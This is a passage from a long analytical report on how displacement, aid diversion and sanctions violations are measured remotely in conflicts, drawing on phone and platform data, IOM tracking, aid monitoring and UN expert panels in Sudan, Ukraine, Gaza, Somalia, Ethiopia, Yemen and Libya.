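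The researchers followed 1.9 million SIM cards, the chips that identify subscribers to a network. Each had been used for a call in the six weeks before the earthquake and another between 18 May and 18 June. The first condition excluded relief workers who arrived later. The second excluded phones lost in the rubble and must also have excluded many of the dead. Because it depended on calls made in May and June, nobody could have produced these exact figures during the emergency.

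On the day of the earthquake, 809,573 of the SIMs were in the capital, which had 2.6 million people, so each SIM represented 3.2 people. Nineteen days later, 197,484 of those SIMs were elsewhere, which meant an estimated 630,000 people had left. About 120,000 others had moved in, for a net loss of 20 per cent of the city's population.

Haiti's civil protection agency, which relied largely on counting people on departing buses and ships, had a fairly similar total for 17 February, at 511,405 compared with 580,000 from the phone data. But the two estimates differed on where people had gone. For two of Haiti's departments, the agency's estimate of arrivals was almost certainly too low, because it was smaller than the number of SIM cards that had moved there.

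A later UN survey of 2,500 households in the capital found a pattern of destinations much like the one in the phone data. About 24 per cent of people in the surveyed households had left at some point, and the phone data put 24 per cent of the city's population away on day 19. The match between these totals is partly luck, because the survey counted even short trips and missed households that never came back. *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, a systematic review, graded the study's evidence "very low". The grading scale favours controlled trials, which are impossible for earthquakes, but a single survey that was not designed to test phone data is still weak support for the method.

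The method's speed is less doubtful. When cholera broke out in Haiti that October, Bengtsson and colleagues sent relief agencies data on movements out of the affected area within 12 hours of receiving the records. Wilson, zu Erbach-Schoenberg and colleagues also used phone data after Nepal's 2015 earthquake, as described in *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data* (2016).

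### Commuters and silent phones

In phone location data, someone who works in another town will look displaced every weekday. Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo (2026), in *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data*, tried to correct for this in Aparri, a Philippine municipality hit by a typhoon in September 2025. About 12 per cent of the subscribers in their sample usually spent weekdays in a different municipality. When the researchers stopped counting these people as displaced on days they were at their usual workplace, the displacement estimate for the day after landfall fell from 11.3 to 9.2 per cent.

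Silent phones caused much more uncertainty. On 28 September, 9.2 per cent of subscribers were away from where the researchers expected them to be, and the researchers could not locate another 21.8 per cent. The displaced share could therefore be from 9.2 per cent, if none of the unlocated subscribers had fled, to 31 per cent, if all of them had. In a municipality of about 69,000 people, that is a range of roughly 6,300 to 21,300.

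Even the lower figure may be too high. The estimate was 6.7 per cent on the day the typhoon struck and 7.5 per cent two weeks later, on Monday 6 October. Some people may have stayed away that long, but some of the "displacement" was probably ordinary travel.

### Ukraine and Gaza

Facebook lets advertisers see how many of its users are in a given area, by age and sex. *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) uses these counts, collected daily from 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began. It estimates that 5.3 million people had left their home region for another part of Ukraine by 14 March.

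Their method needed an extra step because people's use of Facebook changes in a war. After scaling users up to people, the researchers multiplied every region's estimate by the same correction:

correction = (population before the war − refugees abroad) / sum of the uncorrected regional estimates

This correction makes the regional estimates add up to the right national total, but it can also create movement that never happened. Suppose two regions each have a million people and 400,000 users, and a damaged network cuts the first region's users to 200,000. The uncorrected estimates are 500,000 and 1,000,000. To restore the total of two million, the correction raises them to about 667,000 and 1,333,000, so about 333,000 people seem to have moved from the first region to the second.

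In Luhansk and Donetsk, the number of users fell to zero on 12 March. Leasure and colleagues assumed that the networks had failed and used the 11 March count from then on, so they could not follow later movements in two of the regions with the heaviest fighting.

Partial failures are harder to recognize. According to the Facebook data, more than 528,000 people, or 52 per cent of the population, had left the Kherson region by 14 May, and 522,000 of them were back by 17 May. Leasure and colleagues suggest that Russian roadblocks turned people back. That probably happened to some, but a brief loss of access to Facebook would produce the same dip and is more plausible than half a million people leaving and returning. Kherson's swings were also similar for every age group and both sexes, whereas in Kyiv more women than men had left.

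The national estimate was still useful. It roughly agreed with a telephone survey of 2,000 people by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency. That agreement helped give the UN confidence to raise its official figure from about 1.6 million to 6.48 million in mid-March. However, neither source could reach people who had no working phone or internet connection.

*Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani, 2025) used GPS locations that apps had collected from 25 million devices. Only 6 million of the devices appeared both before and after the invasion. The paper estimated that about 10 million people were away from their home region in late July and August 2022. Its estimate based on moves between districts instead of regions peaked at over 17 million in mid-June. Most people flee only a short distance,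 so the number counted as displaced depends heavily on which boundaries an analyst uses.

Estimates of how many had returned were less consistent. Iradukunda and colleagues tried two definitions of a return. Under one, returns rose from 1 million to 4 million over the period, and under the other they fell from over 2 million to about 500,000. They preferred the first because a decline seemed unrealistic after Russian troops had withdrawn from the north. That is reasonable, but because they chose the method using their expectations, the result is weak evidence that those expectations were right. They estimated just over 2 million returns in late August, when IOM's survey estimated 6 million.

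*Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics* (Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, 2026) estimates that up to 70 per cent of adults in Gaza were displaced between October 2023 and May 2024, compared with a peak of 22 per cent in Ukraine. By 7 February 2024, Rafah, in the far south, held 979,000 adults, six times as many as before the war. For the first three months, the displacement estimates were closest to the number of people in shelters run by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. From December they moved towards UNRWA's much larger figure for everyone displaced. The change makes some sense because the shelters were overflowing, but the estimates would be better supported if they had matched the same figure throughout.

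The Facebook counts also missed much of the displacement. They excluded children under 13, who make up 40 per cent of Gaza's population, and did not capture moves within a governorate. Khan Younis had 230,000 adults before the war, 515,000 in late November and 224,000 in January. By January the method would have recorded almost no displacement there, even if most of the adults had come from somewhere else.

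### Where people went, but not why

Phone and platform data are best at detecting large movements of users across a boundary, especially sudden ones. They can't show why people moved, because a family that fled shelling produces the same record as one that left to find work. Seasonal migration makes it harder to identify movement caused by violence, and *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) examines how the two interact in Afghanistan.

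The data also provide little information about people who can't leave or who have died. Bengtsson and colleagues suggested that researchers might one day estimate deaths from the number of phones that stop responding. This method would have failed in El Fasher, where RSF fighters took people's phones. A phone that stopped responding could have belonged to someone who was dead, in prison or safely in Chad, and a stolen phone that a fighter carried to another town might have counted as a displaced person.

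### How IOM counts people in Sudan

There appears to be no published phone-based estimate of displacement in Sudan's current war. The official figures come from IOM's Displacement Tracking Matrix (DTM), which relies mainly on local informants. IOM hires enumerators for their knowledge of an area, and they repeatedly ask informants how many displaced people and returnees live there. The enumerators have worked both in person and remotely during the war. Early in the conflict, IOM warned that its figures were preliminary and might change after verification.

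In mid-2025 the network had 550 field workers and nearly 11,000 informants covering more than 11,400 sites, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Nearly 1.65 million IDPs return home as Sudan displacement numbers fall*. That is slightly less than one informant per site, so the counts for many sites must depend on one person's estimate. IOM's total for the January 2025 peak, 11,585,384, is therefore much less exact than it looks.

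By June 2026 the total had fallen by 24 per cent to 8.8 million, which IOM attributed to people returning after the army recaptured territory, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan internal displacement drops to 8.8 million as returns rise, UN says* (2026). People were still being displaced, which the falling total did not show. In August IOM put the total at 8.6 million but also reported that fighting had displaced at least 200,000 more people since late 2025, according to allAfrica's *200,000 Newly Displaced As Fighting and Floods Intensify* (2026). The total rose slightly in October, with increases in seven states, according to Radio Dabanga's *IOM* (2026).

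Informants can report why people moved as well as how many. IOM's *DTM Sudan Focused Flash Alert* (2026) lists 85 incidents that drove people from their homes in the Kordofan region between 25 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. IOM traced 132,693 people displaced from the region to 678 locations, some in distant states. It also surveys households about their needs and whether they plan to move again, as in *DTM Sudan Displacement and Return Overview (2)*. Elsewhere, IOM stops travellers and asks why they are moving. *Predicting the role of inequalities on human mobility patterns* (2024) used such interviews from South Sudan, but warns that they cover only certain transit points at certain hours and aren't representative.

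An informant such as a community leader may exaggerate if he expects aid to depend on the count, or may have lost track of who has left. According to IOM's *About DTM Sudan*, the DTM works with Sudan's Humanitarian Aid Commission, a government body. This may help it gain access to army-held areas, but it could make informants in RSF territory wary. Authorities can also keep enumerators out. In a separate exercise, REACH, a humanitarian research initiative, collected data at 291 of 310 displacement sites in six states, and authorities restricted access to nine of the others.

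Even so, IOM's approach suits Darfur better than call records would, because an enumerator can visit a town that has no working cell tower. Phone data might be a useful check in Port Sudan or Khartoum, where IOM could send someone to any area where the data differed sharply from the informants' reports.

### Who controls the data

| Data | Who holds it | What it misses | How outsiders can lose access |
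|---|---|---|---|
| Call detail records | Phone operators | People without phones, and places without working towers | The operator refuses, or an armed group takes it over |
| GPS locations from apps | Data brokers | People without smartphones | The broker raises its price or changes its terms |
| Platform audience counts | Social media companies | Non-users, young children and short moves | The company changes its product |
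| Informant counts | IOM | Places without a reliable informant | Authorities keep enumerators out |

Bengtsson and colleagues recommended making agreements with mobile operators before an emergency. Even a willing operator may limit what researchers can check. In the Philippines, Globe Telecom gave Idzalika and colleagues one location per subscriber per day but kept secret how it chose that location. In Sudan, researchers would also have to consider who controls the operator. RSF fighters reportedly seized telecom data centers in Khartoum, which would have given them access to any call records stored there.

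A platform can withdraw data without intending harm. On 15 May 2024, Facebook stopped providing audience counts based on users' current location, as part of a planned worldwide change. Israel's ground invasion of Rafah had begun on 6 May, so Darin and colleagues lost their data before the most intensive part of the evacuation. The counts had been free to anyone with a Facebook account, but Iradukunda and colleagues had to buy their GPS data from a vendor under a nondisclosure agreement. They can't share the data or name the vendor, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

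### The danger to the people tracked

Location records can identify people even after their names are removed. Idzalika and colleagues cite research showing that four points in space and time are enough to single out 95 per cent of people. An intelligence officer who knew where an activist had been on four occasions could probably find her in the data, then see where she slept last night.

Under the proposed safeguards, the operator would replace phone numbers with codes and keep the only key. Analysts would work in a secure system and take out only totals for whole municipalities, leaving out any that are too small. They would also use one location per day instead of a detailed track. Facebook's counts had a similar protection, because the company did not give reliable figures for groups of fewer than 1,000 users.

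These rules protect individuals better than they protect groups. An armed force doesn't need anyone's name to shell a town where 20,000 people have just arrived, or to block a road that displaced people are using. Leasure and colleagues warn that detailed, up-to-date maps could help someone target displaced people or stop them from leaving. They relied on UN colleagues to help decide what to release. Publishing later or with less detail would reduce the danger, but it would make the maps less useful to people sending food and water. The people on the maps have no say in these decisions. Facebook's users had agreed to let the company use their data for marketing, not for research or relief work.

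The safeguards also apply only to the people who adopt them. An army that controls a phone company can read the original records. If university researchers can buy data on the movements of 25 million devices in a country at war, an intelligence service presumably can too.

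## Detecting aid diversion without access to the area

Relief agencies use displacement counts to decide how much food and money an area needs, but the counts don't show who ends up with the aid. Aid is diverted when someone other than the intended recipients takes it. A soldier might steal a lorryload of wheat, or a camp manager might add invented families to a list and collect their rations. In 2023, donors held back aid to Somalia and Ethiopia because of diversion that had gone on for months or years while agencies were monitoring their programmes.

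### Checking a delivery from a distance

An agency that can't send its own staff usually depends on a local partner's reports, so it looks for other evidence to check them against. One option is third-party monitoring, which means paying a separate organization to check deliveries in places the agency or donor can't visit.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party monitors | Missing or short deliveries at the sites they visit | Someone bribes or threatens them, or prepares for the visit |
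| Calls to recipients | Rations that never arrived | The distributor supplies the phone numbers, or people are afraid to talk |
| Complaint lines | Demands for payment, or unfair exclusion | Callers fear losing their aid, or nobody follows up |
| Biometric registration | Invented people and double claims | Officials decide who can register, or take the aid after the scan |
| Geotagged photographs | Goods that never reached the site | Someone removes the goods after taking the picture |
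| Market checks | Donated goods on sale | Traders repack the goods |
| Comparing lists with independent population estimates | Padded lists | The same local official supplies both numbers |

A geotagged photograph records when and where someone took it. It might show that sacks of grain were at a school at noon on Tuesday, but not where they were on Wednesday.

Observers can check markets for diverted aid without the distributor's cooperation. In Somalia, monitors found nutrition supplies from the UN children's agency, UNICEF, on sale in 17 of 51 markets, according to *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4. But finding a packet on a stall doesn't establish who sold it to the trader, or even that it is genuine. The Office of Inspector General of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) found 25 online listings that appeared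 to offer the agency's therapeutic food, but could not verify the quantity or authenticity, according to *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia*.

Comparing lists can reveal theft on a larger scale:

surplus rations = people on the list − eligible people living there

A new register of camps around the Somali city of Baidoa, commissioned by the UN World Food Programme (WFP), listed 45 per cent fewer households needing aid than the old one, U4 reports. Some of the households no longer listed may have been real families whom the new criteria classed as less needy, so the gap doesn't show how many were invented. A visiting enumerator can also get a false count, because camp managers have reportedly moved displaced people between sites to influence assessments.

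### Somalia: diversion after delivery

Somalia had more monitoring than most places. Aid organizations there pioneered third-party monitoring, and the UN set up a unit in 2011 to manage the risk of diversion, according to Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*. The UN had also introduced biometric registration and spot checks after earlier scandals, according to Devex's *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia*.

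Even so, UN investigators found diversion at all 55 displacement sites where they collected data. In a confidential 2023 report, they wrote that the findings suggested diversion after delivery was "widespread and systemic", but they did not estimate the total, according to TimesLIVE's *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia* (2023). That description drew on an independent firm's assessment. The UN bodies that took part were more cautious about the scale, U4 notes.

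Much of this aid was cash, which recipients had to share with the people who controlled their camps. U4 cites a study of camps in Mogadishu and Baidoa where owners claimed up to half of each payment. In its example, 10 per cent of the payment went on rent, 10 per cent on security, 10 per cent to employees of the local authority, aid groups or the UN, and 20 per cent to the owner as profit.

Suppose a mother in such a camp receives $100 on her phone and hands over $50. A monitor calls to ask whether the $100 arrived, and she truthfully says yes. The agency's records show that the money was delivered, and a fingerprint scan would only confirm that the right woman received it. To learn who ended up with it, the monitor would have to ask what she paid and to whom, and she would have to feel safe answering. According to Devex, people who refused to pay faced threats of arrest, beatings or loss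 of aid.

Some people dispute that these payments are theft. Camp owners supply land and services that the government doesn't, and some residents describe the payments as reasonable. One researcher U4 cites argues that families would move elsewhere if they got nothing in return. But unlike ordinary rent, the payments are backed by threats of arrest, and donors did not intend half of their money to go to landlords and officials.

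There were many complaint lines, but they were ineffective. Steets and colleagues cite a 2023 mapping exercise that found 72 hotlines across 58 organizations. Of the people they consulted who had given feedback or complained, 65 per cent said they never got a response. In a newer shared system, 97 per cent of the messages were requests for help or information. Given what investigators found at the 55 sites, fear and distrust are more likely explanations for the low number of complaints than a lack of problems.

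The official account doesn't establish what first exposed the diversion. According to Steets and colleagues, humanitarian leaders in Somalia told the UN's Executive Committee in January 2023 that they were worried about the risks of a rapid increase in funding. The Secretary-General then ordered the investigation. A UN spokesperson told Devex that reports of interference had arrived in late 2022. Neither account identifies who made those reports, so they may have come from monitors, residents or aid workers.

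WFP's budget in Somalia grew from $270 million in 2021 to almost $1.27 billion in 2022, while the UN's risk unit had lost most of its staff to other emergencies. Key posts in the unit, including that of its head, were vacant for up to a year and a half.

### Ethiopia: a truck going the wrong way

In Ethiopia, an in-person visit exposed the diversion. USAID resumed regular field visits to the northern region of Tigray in February 2023, three months after a peace agreement, and its staff found evidence of widespread diversion on a trip in March, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025). Luck played a part. *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* (Paravicini and Stecklow, 2024) describes a USAID worker drinking coffee in the town of Sheraro when a truck full of USAID grain drove past, heading away from the camp it was meant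 to supply. The worker and several colleagues followed it.

USAID staff then visited 63 flour mills and markets in seven regions. They found 2,000 tonnes of USAID-branded wheat for sale, according to CTV News' *US says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia*. USAID suspended food aid to Tigray on 3 May and to the whole country on 7 June, and WFP also halted distributions.

Until then, USAID had monitored the programme mainly through online meetings every two weeks with WFP and Catholic Relief Services, its two main partners. One USAID official said these meetings gave staff "rose-colored glasses". The agency had no third-party monitor for the programme, partly because planning and buying the service could take more than two years. Three officials managed $1.4 billion of emergency food awards, and one also managed 30 other awards. The inspector general concluded that better monitoring would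 probably have revealed the diversion earlier.

That is plausible, but some monitors had already found theft. An internal audit by WFP (2023), which covered Ethiopia outside Tigray, found that monitors of any kind reached only 34 per cent of active sites in 2022. But in the country's Somali region, third-party monitors covered 86 per cent of relief and supplementary feeding activities. Together with WFP's own staff, they reported 88 cases of misuse or misappropriation between January and April 2022, involving 261 tonnes of food. WFP recovered 69 tonnes, but its procedures for escalating serious cases did not lead to timely action.

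UN workers and diplomats told Paravicini and Stecklow that WFP had received warnings since 2021 but feared that the government would retaliate by letting fewer trucks into Tigray. WFP said it did not have enough detail to comment on those incidents, and Ethiopia's relief agency denied that the government would have restricted aid. If the warnings were as clear as these sources say, more monitors alone would not have solved the problem.

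USAID and WFP also disagreed about who was responsible. An internal USAID presentation said that the Ethiopian and Tigrayan armies routinely used donated food. Photographed shipping records showed that the Tigrayan army had sent one mill about 3,000 tonnes of wheat in USAID sacks. Both governments denied the allegations. WFP's investigation in Tigray instead attributed most diversion to recipients who sold their rations. A later WFP audit (2025) reported that investigations in three regions had found no evidence that WFP employees or partners ran a large-scale scheme to divert food before distribution.

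These findings are partly compatible, because soldiers could have obtained the food after WFP's partners distributed it. But 3,000 tonnes is 60,000 sacks of 50 kilograms, which would be hard to explain by families selling a sack or two each. Traders could have bought up that many, but someone would have had to organize the buying.

Many families did sell food, and recipients told WFP's auditors that they did so because they needed soap, transport or money to have their grain milled. The 2025 audit criticized WFP for not clearly defining the difference between diversion and such sales. A market check can't separate them either, because a stolen sack looks the same as one that a family sold.

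Paravicini and Stecklow cite a survey of about 5,100 households in Tigray in which severe hunger rose from 5 per cent in February 2023 to 11 per cent in August, partly because food aid was suspended. An agency that suspends food aid on weak evidence of theft could therefore do more harm than the theft itself.

### Yemen's dispute over biometric registration

In Yemen, WFP and the Houthi authorities disagreed over who should control the list of aid recipients. WFP investigated in 2018 after reports that donated food was on sale in the capital, Sanaa. It found that many people on its lists had not received their rations, and accused a local partner connected to the Houthis of fraud. WFP wanted to register recipients with fingerprints and other biometric data, partly to remove invented names. The Houthis objected to a foreign agency controlling this information, citing Yemeni law and national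 security.

In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid for about 850,000 people in Sanaa. The two sides reached an agreement that August, and distributions resumed.

Officials who profited from padded lists had a reason to oppose biometric registration. But the concern about data had some basis, because a record of who lives where would be as useful to an intelligence service as a phone company's call records. Biometrics could have made it harder to collect rations for people who didn't exist, but armed men could still have robbed real recipients of their food after the fingerprint scan.

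### Who pays the monitors

In Afghanistan alone, aid agencies spent an estimated $200 million a year on third-party monitoring in the early 2010s, according to Sagmeister (2015), in *Seven Requirements for Successful Third Party Monitoring*. The agency that runs or funds a programme often pays the firm that checks it, so a firm that keeps finding theft may worry about losing its next contract. U4 cites research on Somalia in which monitors came under pressure to report good results, and some colluded with the organizations they were checking. Interviewees in Puntland, in the north-east, described auditors and evaluators taking bribes to fabricate findings.

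Monitors also need permission from whoever controls the area, and local staff have to go on living there. During one WFP trial in Somalia, security personnel threatened to stop the registration of recipients unless the list included them or their relatives. A monitor who reported this might lose access to the site or endanger his family.

Sometimes the agency itself weakens a monitor's independence. In Ethiopia's Somali region, WFP asked the monitors to scan delivery documents because its government partners weren't doing so reliably. The auditors objected that the monitors were then helping to run the system they were supposed to check.

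Most of these pressures discourage bad news, so a monitor's report of theft is usually stronger evidence than a report that everything is fine.

Evaluations have still found third-party monitoring useful. *The use of third party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) studied Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria and concluded that such monitoring can help agencies and donors verify partners' reports where access is limited, but advised agencies to do as much of their own monitoring as possible. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments* similarly describes it as a last resort, best suited to recording what a project delivered and much weaker at measuring its effects.

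The 2016 study relied on a literature review and interviews with donors, agencies and monitoring firms, many of whom had an interest in defending the practice. But its modest conclusion fits the Ethiopian evidence. A monitor can check the number of sacks in a warehouse against a delivery note, and monitors in the Somali region evidently did this sort of work well enough to find 88 cases. A monitor would struggle much more to find out whether a camp owner took half the food that evening.

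### The US review of theft in Gaza

In June 2025, a USAID bureau completed a review of 156 incidents in which its partners in Gaza had reported the theft or loss of US-funded supplies since October 2023. Israel and the US government had said that Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, was stealing large amounts of aid. Landay (2025), in *USAID analysis found no evidence of massive Hamas theft of Gaza aid*, gives the review's breakdown:

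| Attributed to | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Unknown perpetrators | 63 |
| Armed actors, including gangs | 35 |
| Unarmed people | 25 |
| Direct Israeli military action | 11 |
| Corrupt subcontractors | 11 |
| Others | 6 |
| Corrupt aid group staff | 5 |

The review found no reports alleging that Hamas had benefited from US-funded supplies, and no link between any of the incidents and US-designated terrorist organizations. It also concluded that Israeli military actions had directly or indirectly caused 44 of the losses. These included the 11 in the table and cases in which the military made aid groups use dangerous routes. CNN's Hansler reported that loss, theft, diversion, fraud or waste had affected less than 1 per cent of USAID-funded aid.

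The State Department disputed the findings and said there was video of Hamas looting aid, but did not supply any. A White House spokesperson questioned whether the review existed. The Israeli military said its intelligence showed that Hamas had diverted up to 25 per cent of aid supplies to give to its fighters or sell, but Israel had not published proof of systematic theft. Hamas denied the accusations.

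The lack of reports about Hamas is meaningful evidence because, according to the review, partners tended to over-report theft by designated groups for fear of losing US funding. But partners often discovered a theft without learning who had done it, so some of the 63 unknown perpetrators, or the 35 armed ones, could have had unrecognized ties to Hamas. The reviewers had also lost access to classified intelligence while the government was dismantling USAID. They acknowledged that some aid might have gone to Hamas administrators because partners couldn't vet recipients.

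The figure of less than 1 per cent covers only reported losses of US-funded aid, so it doesn't refute the Israeli figure of up to 25 per cent. In Ethiopia, WFP's systems recorded losses of about 1 per cent of the food it distributed between June 2021 and August 2022, months before USAID found donated wheat in mills and markets across the country.

The review makes it hard to believe that Hamas was regularly seizing US-funded convoys, since aid groups would probably have noticed and had good reason to report it. It provides much less evidence about whether Hamas taxed traders or took food from families after distribution. Finding that out would require tracing Hamas's income, which is closer to the work of sanctions investigators than that of aid monitors.

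## UN sanctions panels as investigators

Sanctions investigators trace weapons, aircraft, companies and income, and they name the people they hold responsible. At the United Nations, Panels of Experts do much of this work. Each panel is a small team, appointed under a Security Council resolution, that investigates violations of a sanctions regime such as an arms embargo. Five experts signed the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024).

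Panels have a formal standing that other outside observers, such as university labs, don't have. When a panel asks a government who operated a cargo plane, it asks on behalf of the Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member. But it can't search a warehouse, seize a bank's records or force a witness to talk.

### How a panel works

A UN Security Council resolution sets what the panel investigates and when it must report. For Sudan, the Council asked for an interim report by 12 March 2026 and a final one by 13 July. The final report goes to the Council only "after discussion with the Committee", which includes all 15 Council members. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so a single member can delay a decision.

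Between deadlines, the experts travel, interview people and write letters. They might ask a manufacturer who bought a component, an aviation authority who registered a plane, or a bank who controls an account. They check the answers against flight and ship tracking, company registers, satellite images and videos. The Sudan panel learned, for example, that the RSF and its associates had built a network of as many as 50 companies, and that a bank important to the RSF's finances had received $50 million from Sudan's central bank the month before the war began.

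Panels follow a Council working group's 2006 guidelines, which call for verified information and a chance for the accused to reply. The Sudan panel compared accounts from several kinds of source before accepting a claim. This standard is lower than a criminal court's. Nobody cross-examines the witnesses, and panels keep many of them anonymous for their safety.

Access is often the hardest part. The UN's Sudan panel visited ten countries in 2023 but couldn't enter Darfur. The following year it reached Port Sudan, but Chad did not respond to its request to visit the border, according to the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025). The work can also be dangerous. In March 2017, armed men in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, two members of the UN's expert group there.

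### A drone engine in Yemen

Tracing components works best when a weapon leaves wreckage. A drone contains many commercial parts, such as an engine, circuit boards and the small motors that move its control surfaces. Some of these carry serial numbers. The panel asks the maker who bought the part with that number, then asks that buyer who bought it next, and continues until someone has no record or won't answer.

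In its January 2019 report, the Yemen panel traced a German-made engine, of a type used in Houthi drones, through a Greek company to Iran. The German and Greek companies kept sales records and had good reason to cooperate. The panel had no such help in tracing the engine beyond Iran.

A part becomes harder to trace each time it is resold. If each of four successive buyers has a 0.8 chance of keeping a record and sharing it, the chance of tracing the part through all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Even complete records show only where the part went, not necessarily who fitted it to a weapon or smuggled that weapon into Yemen.

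The panel had been careful about this gap a year earlier, when it examined the remains of missiles that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia. It concluded that the missiles were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the embargo began, but it had not identified the supplier. It therefore faulted Iran for failing to prevent the transfer, not for carrying it out. Iran denied supplying the missiles. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have expressed concern about the finding, and the Council renewed the panel's mandate without that language.

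### Planes to eastern Chad

In Sudan, the panel had to identify cargo it could not inspect. From June 2023, flight trackers recorded many cargo planes flying from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to Am Djarass, a small airport in eastern Chad. The UAE said the planes carried humanitarian supplies, particularly for a field hospital for Sudanese refugees. Flight data alone could not show whether this was true.

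The UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan filled the gap with human sources, including local leaders and members of armed groups in Chad and Darfur. Several described workers unloading weapons and ammunition from the planes several times a week. Convoys of one to three trucks, each with an armed escort, then left by the airport's western gate and handed the shipments to the RSF at the border. The RSF took them to its base at Zuruk, in North Darfur, and sent most of them on to Khartoum by smugglers' roads. The panel also identified a supply route through southern Libya for fuel, vehicles and ammunition, and one through South Sudan for fuel.

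The panel judged the allegations about Am Djarass "credible". That seems fair, because the sources described the same route in detail and the RSF began to use heavier weapons in Darfur soon after the flights started. But the panel did not name the sources, so readers can't judge whether they were independent of each other or had a reason to blame the UAE. A real field hospital wouldn't disprove the allegations, because the same airlift could carry both medicine and ammunition.

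The panel gave the UAE and Chad little time to reply. It sent them its findings on 14 December 2023 and submitted its report to the committee on 22 December. The UAE denied shipping arms in a letter dated 21 December, which the panel attached to the report. Chad had not replied when the report was submitted. The UAE held a Council seat until the end of that month, so it was a member of the committee that received the accusations against it.

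### The El Geneina estimate

The panel's most quoted finding is that between 10,000 and 15,000 people were killed in the West Darfur city of El Geneina in 2023. It is also one of the hardest to check, because the body of the report attributes the range to "intelligence sources" and doesn't explain how they arrived at it. Those sources may have relied on intercepted messages, lists of the dead, or only a local official's guess.

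The estimate lost its qualifications as people repeated it. The panel's own summary left out the intelligence sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that the RSF had killed that many people, although the panel's estimate does not break down the deaths by perpetrator or distinguish civilians from fighters. A news agency report, *Up to 15,000 dead in war-plagued Darfur town, UN experts say*, kept the attribution.

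The UN's humanitarian office, using ACLED's data, put deaths in the whole of Sudan at about 12,000 by 7 December 2023. The panel's range for one city is 83 to 125 per cent of that figure. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless ACLED missed a large share of the killing, which is quite possible, since many deaths in Khartoum later turned out to be missing from every list.

The panel's account of how the attack happened is much better supported than the number. The panel used interviews and other evidence to divide the violence into nine phases between 24 April and 4 November. It described the RSF shelling districts where the Masalit ethnic group lived, placing snipers around the city and attacking people as they fled. It also named local Arab leaders who had met the RSF's leadership in January and recruited fighters in exchange for money.

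The commanders the panel named included Abdel-Rahman Juma Barktallah, the RSF's head in West Darfur. The state's governor was last seen with him on 14 June, the day the governor was killed. The Security Council's committee put Barktallah under sanctions in November 2024. The United States had already barred him from entry in September 2023, so the panel's report was not the only reason to act. But the UN listing obliges every member state to freeze his assets and refuse him entry.

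### Fuel and pickups in Libya

Investigators in Libya have to deal with two rival administrations, each with its own officials and records. The state oil company sells imported fuel at a heavily subsidized price, so smugglers can profit by loading it onto tankers and selling it abroad. Officials at the company's headquarters in Tripoli can tell investigators which exports it authorized. But Khalifa Haftar's forces control the east, including the port of Benghazi, and officials there have little reason to help document smuggling.

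Investigators can compare authorized exports with what ships do. Most large ships broadcast their position and their draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. If a tanker arrives with a draught of 5 metres and leaves with one of 8, it has probably taken on cargo. This is only a clue, because the crew enters the draught by hand and can switch off the transmitter.

Finding out who profits requires company and financial records, because satellite images of a company's tankers don't show who controls it. A 288-page report by the Libya panel, which Middle East Eye obtained before its scheduled release in April 2026, links Haftar and his son Saddam to smuggling of oil, fuel and arms. According to the report, Saddam Haftar indirectly controls Arkenu, Libya's first privately owned oil company.

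The panel also examined the ship Aya 1, which carried 240 pickup trucks from the UAE, 86 of them armoured, according to Dispatch Risk's *Libya* (2026). A European Union naval mission enforcing the embargo had inspected the cargo, yet the vehicles still reached Misrata and Benghazi. The newspaper Il Foglio exposed the operation in August 2025, and the panel's report, released on 20 April 2026, confirmed the story and named the businessman Ahmed Alushibe, also known as Ahmed Gadalla, as the head of the network (Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation Irini on arms trafficking* (2026)). The inspectors had physical access to the trucks, which most outside observers lack, so the failure came after detection.

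The Libya panel checks suspected arms flights for a combination of warning signs, such as a transponder that stops transmitting near the border, repeated changes of ownership and missing cargo documents. Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, but several on the same flight justify writing to the operator and to the country that registered the plane.

Being named in a report does not seem to have deterred many states. In its 2021 report, which also contained a much-discussed passage on an autonomous drone, the panel called the embargo "totally ineffective", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*. Five years later it found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Pakistan was on the Security Council at the time, and to the panel's credit, it published the finding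 anyway.

### Late reports and leaked ones

A panel's findings are usually months old when the public sees them. The killings in El Geneina peaked in June 2023. The panel gave its report to the committee that December, and on 7 February 2024 Human Rights Watch still described it as unpublished, though journalists had it. The time a report spends with the committee varies a great deal:

| Report | Given to the committee | Considered by the committee | Days between |
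|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, covering 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 15 January 2024 | 24 |
| Libya, 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 23 |
| Sudan, covering 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 9 April 2025 | 107 |

The Libya dates come from the UN's *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024). When the second Sudan report finally came out, the committee had no chair, so the Council's president had to send it on.

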